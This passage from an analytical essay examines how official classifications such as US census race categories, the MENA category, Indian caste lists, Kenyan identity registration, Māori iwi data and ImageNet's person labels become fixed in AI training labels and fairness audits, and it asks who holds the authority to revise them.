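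Such cases occur beyond this example. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can match the outcomes it influences even when it has the highest performative risk of any available model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a model as an intervention, like giving a drug, so data gathered under one model may be a poor guide to the effects of another.

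The feedback resembles Hacking's looping effect, except that the jobseekers don't need to know how the office has classified them. Its strength depends on how much people respond to the predictions. Perdomo and other colleagues later studied a system in Wisconsin's public schools that predicts which pupils will drop out. Using nearly a decade of data, they found that it ranked pupils accurately and may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect. If nobody at a school acts on the scores, the model doesn't affect the data.

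*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticizes this literature for treating the feedback as a technical problem, and argues that institutions should keep supervising such systems instead of looking for a stable point. The employment office example supports that view, because its model is stable but still wrong about what people could do.

### Do categories now emerge from the data?

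The lock-in of official categories may be a passing problem if the sociologist Marion Fourcade and the legal scholar Jeff Gordon are right. In *Learning Like a State* (2020), they argue that the modern state no longer has to simplify society before governing it, the way Scott's foresters did with their size classes. Governments now collect so much data, they write, that "categories emerge inductively from regularities observed in the data". A later system would then not be stuck with a fixed list.

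Some evidence suggests that AI systems don't always need official categories. Models predict how individuals rate comments better when they learn each person's habits than when they use age or education. Anthropic's public-input project grouped people into two camps by their votes rather than by income. Togo's phone model used patterns of calls and spending that no ministry had defined as signs of poverty.

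But in Togo those patterns were inputs, and the model's label still came from a household survey with an official way of measuring consumption. The Chinese police cameras used official ethnic names, and India's publicly funded language models aim to cover the 22 languages listed in the constitution. In these cases the data can suggest new ways to predict a target that somebody has already defined. *Learning Like a State* itself notes that digital firms try to profit from data "minted" by the state, which is consistent with official records still being valuable.

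Categories derived from data also depend on what people chose to record. The DHS wealth index, which often separates urban from rural households more than rich from poor ones, would have been different if interviewers had asked more about land and livestock.

Emergent categories can also be harder to revise. A Khatri in 1901 could protest a caste's rank because officials had named the caste, but nobody can petition to leave an unnamed cluster that may change with next month's data. Fourcade and Gordon similarly argue that the data-driven state may be less accountable than the one before it. In a later essay, *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade still call machine learning an engine of classification, like bureaucracy, though one that sorts people very differently. So their account describes many inputs and some commercial targeting well, but it fits much less well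 the labels and tests where official categories are most likely to be locked in.

### Can language models recode everything?

Language models could make it cheap to escape lock-in to old categories, because they can sort the same written answers under either the current list or next year's. If coding each of Spain's 420,000 business descriptions took 500 tokens (pieces of words) and a million tokens cost $1, the whole job would cost about $210.

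Barragán and colleagues were less optimistic. In a 2025 comparison of methods, they rated a language model with no extra training or reference material far below the best method available, and listed confidentiality among its drawbacks. They judged that a model with access to the classification's documents would probably match the best method. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the low rating may well be out of date. The work is also hard for people, because many descriptions are vague and the boundaries between classes are sometimes unclear even to experts.

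As with India's caste answers, experts would still have to check a sample by hand for each new list, but that is little work compared with surveying 110,000 businesses. If an office has kept the original words, recoding them with a language model seriously weakens the fourth premise.

A language model can't reclassify people where an office kept only the code. The Adult dataset contains no written answers about race, so a model asked to pick out the Pacific Islanders could only guess from a person's birthplace and job.

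Easier recoding does not remove the other causes. Fairness researchers have had a free replacement for Adult with up-to-date categories since 2021, but many still use Adult so that they can compare their results with earlier papers. A hiring company could have a language model sort its applicants under the 2024 race categories in an afternoon, but New York's rule would still require its auditor to report the ratios for the categories on the EEO-1.

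## Who can revise the categories

New York's hiring auditors will keep counting Middle Eastern applicants as White until someone with the authority to change a federal form changes it. The argument's fifth premise is that people with this authority also have power over what AI optimizes for.

A developer can merge two categories in one line of code, but splitting one usually requires the office that asks the question to collect new answers. If the office stops asking it, developers can't restore the category.

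| Who | What they can change | How | When an AI objective changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Which categories the law recognizes and what depends on them | Statutes | When the law regulates a tool, or fixes the answer the tool has to give |
| Statistical offices | Questions, answer boxes, coding frames | Tests, consultation, official notices | When developers adopt the new data |
| Courts | Whether a category, or a way of collecting it, is lawful | Rulings, if somebody sues | When a ruling removes data or sets conditions on its use |
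| The people classified | Their own answers, and how much pressure officials feel | Petitions, campaigns, lawsuits, refusing to answer | Mostly when one of the others responds |
| AI developers | Labels, test groups, benchmarks | Editing their own files | At once, for anyone who uses the new version |

Legislatures delegate much of the power to revise categories. India's Parliament amends the lists of Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes itself, so a program that checks eligibility has to change when the lists do. But officials chose the wording of the caste question in the 2027 census. The US Congress has final authority over the census, but the Office of Management and Budget, a White House office, decides which races federal agencies count.

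### American race categories from 1977 to 2024

In 1976 Congress passed a law requiring federal agencies to collect figures on Americans of Spanish origin. The next year OMB issued a standard list of racial and ethnic categories for all agencies, known as Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. It had four races (American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity.

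OMB's 1997 revision let people choose more than one race and separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, the change missing from the Adult dataset. Both changes first appeared in the 2000 census, according to Pew Research Center's *Counting Race*, a history of the census categories.

The Census Bureau can change the totals substantially without changing OMB's list of categories. The number of Americans recorded under two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, although the race categories were the same. Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* that the Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. The Bureau also writes the code list that assigns each written answer to a category, and in November 2024 it asked the public to comment on a new version (Census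 Bureau, 2024).

The longest campaign over the standards has been for a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category. Early immigrants from the region had wanted to be classified as white, because only white people and people of African descent could then become naturalized citizens. In 1915 a Syrian named George Dow persuaded a federal appeals court that Syrians were white. Many of the immigrants' descendants felt that being counted as white hid them. Arab American groups asked for a separate category during the 1990s review, but OMB turned them down, partly because supporters didn't agree on who would belong to it.

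In 2015, the Census Bureau tested a box for Middle Eastern or North African origin on about 1.2 million homes. A coalition letter that the League of Women Voters (2026) joined summarizes the results. When the form had the box, 79 percent of people of Middle Eastern or North African origin ticked it. The share who reported only "White" was 85.5 percent without the box and 20 percent with it. Some people may have ticked the box because it was there. But the totals for Black, Asian and Pacific Islander people did not change significantly, so the new form wasn't changing answers indiscriminately.

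The same test combined the race and Hispanic questions into one. When the questions are separate, many Hispanic people find no race that fits them and choose "Some other race", which 15.1 percent of respondents selected in 2020. In the test, about 1 percent chose it on the combined question. Wang reports that some researchers object that combining the questions could blur the distinction between race and ethnicity and make statistics on Black Latinos less detailed.

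The first Trump administration stalled the revision before the 2020 census, and the Biden administration restarted it in 2022. According to *OMB announces new agency standards* (2024), a summary by the law firm Littler, career staff from 35 agencies worked on it for 21 months, received over 20,000 comments and held 94 listening sessions. In March 2024, OMB adopted the new standards, which use one question with seven categories and an instruction to select all that apply.

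### How many people are Middle Eastern or North African?

Estimates of the new group's size in 2024 range from 3.1 to 5.2 million depending on the definition, according to *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Meguerditchian, 2026). The lower figure, 3,095,000, counts people who report an ancestry from the region. The higher one, 5,197,000, is 68 percent larger because it also includes people identified by birthplace, language, family relationship or a written answer to the race question.

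Part of the recent growth also comes from a change in method, because Pew used the race answers in 2024 but not in 2021. The broad estimate rose 13 percent between those years, while the estimate based on ancestry alone rose 6 percent. A third figure, from the 2020 census, is the roughly 3.5 million people who wrote in a Middle Eastern or North African identity without having a box to tick. About 80 percent of them wrote it under "White".

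None of these figures is wrong. A hospital looking for patients who need an Arabic interpreter should probably start with language, while a study of hiring discrimination might want to count the people employers perceive as Middle Eastern, a group that none of Pew's definitions captures.

OMB gave agencies until March 2029 to adopt the new categories. The second Trump administration moved the deadline to 28 September 2029 and is reconsidering the standards. In May 2026 the Census Bureau halted its plan to use the new categories in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey. The coalition letter points out that if the survey doesn't change until 2029, the first results will arrive in September 2030, too late to help with that year's census.

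### The proposal to stop asking about race

On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau published a proposed rule that would bar questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census. The rule would also exclude noncitizens without a green card from the totals that determine each state's seats in the House of Representatives. The Bureau proposed the two provisions independently, so it could adopt one without the other.

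The Census Bureau's main argument is constitutional. According to the summary of its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the purpose of the census is to divide House seats among the states, and the count "should be colorblind" and undistorted by "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". The Bureau also argues that a shorter form would encourage more people to respond, that collecting demographic data puts respondents' privacy at risk, and that government records now make some questions less necessary.

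The constitutional point shows that a census could omit the question about race, but not that it should. Every census since 1790 has recorded race in some form, and the courts have allowed officials to ask for more than a headcount.

The claim about response rates is plausible, but the Bureau hasn't field-tested it. Its 2026 trial used the American Community Survey form, with the same race questions as in 2020. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026) reports that the Bureau had already cut the trial from six sites to two. As for privacy, Schneider's *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* (2026) points out that the administration had only that summer banned the privacy protections the Bureau adopted for the 2020 census.

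Critics warn of practical losses if the 2030 census stops collecting race and ethnicity data. Map-makers and courts use census counts by race to decide whether voting districts dilute minority votes, and MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organization, says it could not bring and win such cases without reliable data. Some tribal grant programmes allocate money by the census's American Indian or Alaska Native count, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Insights Association, the market research trade body, warns in *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) that the change would "hobble" the industry's work.

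The Bureau would still ask about race on the American Community Survey, and it could take race from government records. Its proposal doesn't explain whether records would replace people's own answers, though Contreras notes that the Bureau already combines sources to assign a race when it works with such data. If it did this for the whole population, someone would have to choose between records that disagree. A model trained to make that choice would predict race, and its labels would naturally come from people's answers to earlier censuses. Removing the census question could then lead the state to predict race instead of relying on what people report.

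Anyone could comment on the proposal until 2 November. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the rule, counts 149,928 submissions. An outside analysis of the 52,424 published by mid-October found that 86 percent opposed the proposal as a whole. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) lists the institutions and officials that wrote in, including 26 senators from both parties, 26 state attorneys general, the National Congress of American Indians and 153 House Democrats. Forty-five House Republicans wrote in support of the proposal.

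People who comment on a federal rule aren't a representative sample of the public. When Pew polled American adults in June 2025, 46 percent wanted federal surveys to ask about race, 33 percent didn't and 21 percent were unsure. Republicans (52 percent) were more likely than Democrats (43 percent) to favour asking.

Large numbers of comments haven't always changed officials' minds. In 2018 nearly 138,000 comments addressed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and about 99 percent of them opposed it, according to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Overwhelmed By Public Comments Opposing Citizenship Question* (2019). The administration went ahead until the Supreme Court stopped it on procedural grounds. Comments still help opponents in court, because an agency has to respond to serious objections and judges can examine whether it did. The people whom the categories describe have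 also lost a less public way to influence them. In March 2025 the administration moved to abolish the Bureau's advisory committee on race and ethnicity, through which community leaders had questioned its staff, as Amsterdam News' *will project 2025 taget us through the census* (2025) reports.

By early December the Bureau had not issued a final rule. It has to send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. Lawsuits are likely, and a new president could withdraw the rule after January 2029, though printing of the forms is due to begin that year.

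### From a federal form to a hiring audit

OMB has adopted the new Middle Eastern or North African category, but before it can reach a hiring program in New York, the EEOC still has to add it to the EEO-1 form, auditors have to collect it from applicants, and vendors have to care about the result. The law firm Orrick told employers in *Employer EEO-1 Reporting* (2024) that it expected the EEO-1 to add the category, but in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the report.

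That would leave a gap in the city's law. Under the New York City Administrative Code, an audit must test for unequal effects on "any component 1 category required to be reported by employers" under the federal regulation. If employers no longer have to report any, a vendor could argue that the law names no categories to test. The city could reply that its council meant the list as it stood in 2021. Employment Law Worldview (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that the federal proposal would not change state and local reporting laws, but New York's audit law takes its categories from the federal form.

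If the EEOC kept the form and added the category, New York City's audits could still omit the group, because the city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Middle Eastern and North African people are 0.9 percent of the U.S. population of about 340 million by Pew's lower estimate and 1.5 percent by its higher one. An auditor could therefore leave them out under either estimate if an employer's applicants resembled the country. Under a similar law in Dearborn, Michigan, where more than half the residents are of this origin, the group would easily exceed the threshold if applicants resembled the city's population.

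The instruction to select all that apply also affects the impact ratio, which depends on how an auditor counts people who tick two races. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 applicants who tick only White, 80 of 200 who tick only Black, and 10 of 50 who tick both. The EEO-1 puts the last 50 under "two or more races". The selection rates are then 50, 40 and 20 percent, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is exactly 0.80, and the low rate for people who ticked both appears separately. If the auditor instead counts those 50 under each race they ticked, the Black rate becomes 90 ÷ 250, or 36 percent, and the White rate 210 ÷ 450, or 46.7 percent. The ratio for Black applicants falls to 0.77, below the federal four-fifths guideline, and the group with the lowest selection rate no longer has its own row. The 2024 standards don't settle which method New York should use.

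### What a missing count does to other data

Most fairness researchers don't use the census itself. The replacement for the Adult dataset draws on the American Community Survey, which still uses the 1997 categories and so classifies people of Middle Eastern origin as White. Dropping race from the census would not remove the survey's race column, but it would weaken the column in a less visible way.

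The survey reaches only a sample, and some groups answer less often than others. The weights that correct for this come from population totals, which start from the census. In Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026), Terri Ann Lowenthal, a consultant on census policy, described the census as the benchmark for the survey.

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 20,000 belong to a minority. A survey reaches 100 members of the minority and 900 other people. When the survey is weighted using the census total, each minority respondent represents 200 people and every other respondent represents about 89. Without the census total, each respondent represents 100 people, and the minority appears to be half its true size. A model that is wrong about 20 percent of the minority and 5 percent of everyone else has an average error of 8 percent with the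 right weights and 6.5 percent with the wrong ones. Training with the wrong weights would also make errors on the minority count half as much as they should.

In 2030, the Bureau could start from the 2020 totals and update them with births, deaths and migration, so the error would probably be small at first and grow over the decade, mostly for groups whose numbers change quickly.

### Kenya's Nubians and the digital register

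Kenya's Nubians descend largely from Sudanese soldiers who served in the British colonial army, many of whom settled at Kibera, now part of Nairobi. After independence, officials often treated them as foreigners. Kenyans need a national identity card to vote, open a bank account or get a formal job, and young Nubians applying for one have had to appear before vetting committees that most other applicants never face. In 2011, an African Union committee on children's rights found that Kenya had discriminated against Nubian children over nationality.

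In 2018 Kenya's parliament amended an existing law to create a single digital register of everyone in the country, the National Integrated Identity Management System. Officials enrolled tens of millions of people the following year and promised each a number, the *Huduma Namba*. The Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights bodies challenged the register in court. The Forum's members feared that a system built on existing identity papers would permanently exclude people who had been refused them.

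In January 2020 the High Court struck out the parts of the law that allowed officials to collect DNA and satellite coordinates of people's homes, and let the rest go ahead only under proper regulations. The judges accepted that some people risked being shut out and told the government to provide for them, but they did not find that the system discriminated against Nubians. The vetting committees continued. In 2021 another High Court judge ruled that the government had rolled out the cards unlawfully, without first assessing the risks to people's data. A later government replaced the scheme.

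The court could remove two kinds of data from any model built on the register and impose rules on the people running it. But it did not change who counts as a Kenyan without further questions, the decision that mattered most to the Nubians.

The accuracy reported for a fingerprint-matching program leaves out people who aren't in the register. If the program recognizes 99 percent of those enrolled, its developers will report 99 percent. But it works for only about 94 percent of a community where 95 percent are enrolled, and about 69 percent where 70 percent are enrolled. Better fingerprint matching can add at most one point to either figure.

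### Indigenous data sovereignty

The Nubians wanted the state to recognize them on the same terms as everybody else. Many Indigenous peoples make a different claim, that a state shouldn't decide alone what it records about them or what happens to the records. Advocates call this Indigenous data sovereignty.

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, set out four principles under the acronym CARE. Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from data about them. Authority to control means that they should have a say in how others govern and use it. Responsibility means that those who work with the data should show how they support the people it describes, and ethics means putting those people's rights and wellbeing first throughout. Stephanie Russo Carroll and colleagues (2020) presented CARE as a complement to FAIR, an older set of principles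 that scientists use to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A well-documented file of tribal health records that anyone can download does well on FAIR but may fail every part of CARE.

New Zealand's 2018 census relied heavily on online forms, and only about 68 percent of Māori responded. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, filled many of the gaps from other government records. But those records contain little information about which iwi (tribe) a person belongs to, and the agency decided not to publish official iwi figures from that census. In the 2023 census, iwi organizations ran part of the collection in some areas.

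In June 2025 the New Zealand government announced that the 2023 census would be the last traditional one. From 2030 Stats NZ is to produce census figures from administrative records, with a smaller annual survey and some targeted collection. The 2023 census cost about NZ$325 million, and responses had become harder to get, so there was a reasonable case for a change. Several Scandinavian countries have done without census forms for years.

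The Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai, who helped found a network called Te Mana Raraunga that has argued since 2015 that Māori should govern Māori data, warned that quality would suffer most for groups that official data already serves badly. Hospitals and tax offices, for example, have little reason to ask about iwi affiliation. Records also accumulate around people who claim benefits or deal with the police and child protection services. A model trained on these records will contain a good deal of information about Māori as clients of the state and much less about them as members of an iwi. The number of Māori seats in parliament has depended on a census question about Māori descent, so officials will also need another source of descent data.

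CARE has no legal force by itself, so Stats NZ can choose whether to follow it. The principles have most effect where a people holds the data. Te Hiku Media kept control of its recordings, so a company that wants to train on them has to accept its terms. But Stats NZ already holds the administrative records, so Māori who dislike how it uses them can't withhold what a hospital recorded years ago.

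### ImageNet's people

Developers can revise a category faster than any of these institutions can. ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, contributed a great deal to modern image recognition. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words compiled at Princeton University, rather than from a state. Of roughly 21,800 categories, 2,832 described people. Some were occupations, but others were insults or judgements that nobody can determine from a photograph, such as "loser" and "kleptomaniac".

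In September 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford put ImageNet Roulette online, a program they had trained on ImageNet's person categories to label any face a visitor uploaded. It labeled some visitors with racial slurs. Within days the ImageNet team announced that it would remove 1,593 of the person categories as unsafe, along with about 600,000 photographs. The team had already been working on the problem for some time and had suspended downloads of the full collection that January, so the publicity may have hurried the decision more than caused it.

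Kaiyu Yang and colleagues (2020) then asked how well a picture could show each of the other 1,239 person categories, and judged only 158 visual enough to keep. A later release left out almost all the person categories.

The revision had little effect on the objective that most researchers were using. The ImageNet benchmark is a subset of 1,000 categories that began as an annual competition, and only three of them describe people: baseball player, groom and scuba diver. A laboratory competing on that score in 2021 was optimizing for nearly the same target as in 2018. Researchers who had trained on the full collection still had their models, and some had copies of the old files.

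Nobody had legal standing to demand that ImageNet change its categories, and its team had no duty to hold a hearing or answer letters. Most of the people in the photographs had never heard of ImageNet, so a person labeled "loser" had to rely on someone famous noticing. The demand came from an artist and an academic whose exhibition was opening in Milan that month, and it worked because the team cared what people thought. An American who objects to the census rule has less influence over the outcome than they did, but the Census Bureau has to accept the comment, and a court can review how the Bureau handled it.

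### Revision by deletion

A government can also revise a category by ending the dataset that contains it. The Federation of American Scientists keeps a list of federal data lost since January 2025, *Dearly Departed Datasets*, which covers individual columns as well as whole collections. Columns on gender identity have been a target. After a January 2025 executive order told agencies to recognize only two sexes, the Justice Department dropped its gender identity questions from the national survey of crime victims. The survey continues, but it can no longer show how often transgender people are victims of crime.

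Whole data collections have also ended. The Agriculture Department announced in 2025 that it would stop its annual report on household food security, which had classified families as food secure or insecure for about three decades. Anyone training a model to predict hunger from shopping or rent data will have no labels after the last survey. The loss of the Demographic and Health Surveys creates the same problem for poverty maps.

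Agencies end datasets under every government, often because money runs out or a better source appears, so a dataset's place on such a list doesn't prove a political motive. The executive order states its motive, though, and so does the EEOC. The commission argues for ending the EEO reports because they are inconsistent with equal employment opportunity, not just because they cost too much.

Volunteers have copied many federal files to keep them available. These copies preserve data the government has already collected, so researchers can still use last year's crime survey. Copies also kept ImageNet's old categories in circulation after its team revised them. But copying can't supply data that no one collected. Private surveys can fill some of the gap, though they cost money, and without the census they have no good population totals for weighting their results.

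### How far revision authority reaches

The American cases suggest that premise 5 is right about removing categories but much too strong about adding them. Two and a half years after OMB adopted the Middle Eastern or North African category, it is still missing from the American Community Survey, the EEO-1 and New York's audits. No law stops a vendor from asking applicants whether they are Middle Eastern and testing its tool on those who are. OMB's change made such testing easier to justify but left others to decide whether to do it. The proposals to end the race question and the EEO-1 need far less cooperation to have an effect, because each would deprive auditors and developers of data they can't easily collect themselves.

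An official who removes a state category mostly removes a means of checking AI systems. If every federal race category vanished, a hiring program trained on past decisions would keep the same loss function, but it would lose its fairness constraint, and outsiders would lose a way to show that it rejects Black applicants more often. So for fairness tests, an official who revises the categories comes close to revising the objective itself. For a benchmark like ImageNet, control over the categories belongs to the people who maintain it and to whoever decides which version to download.
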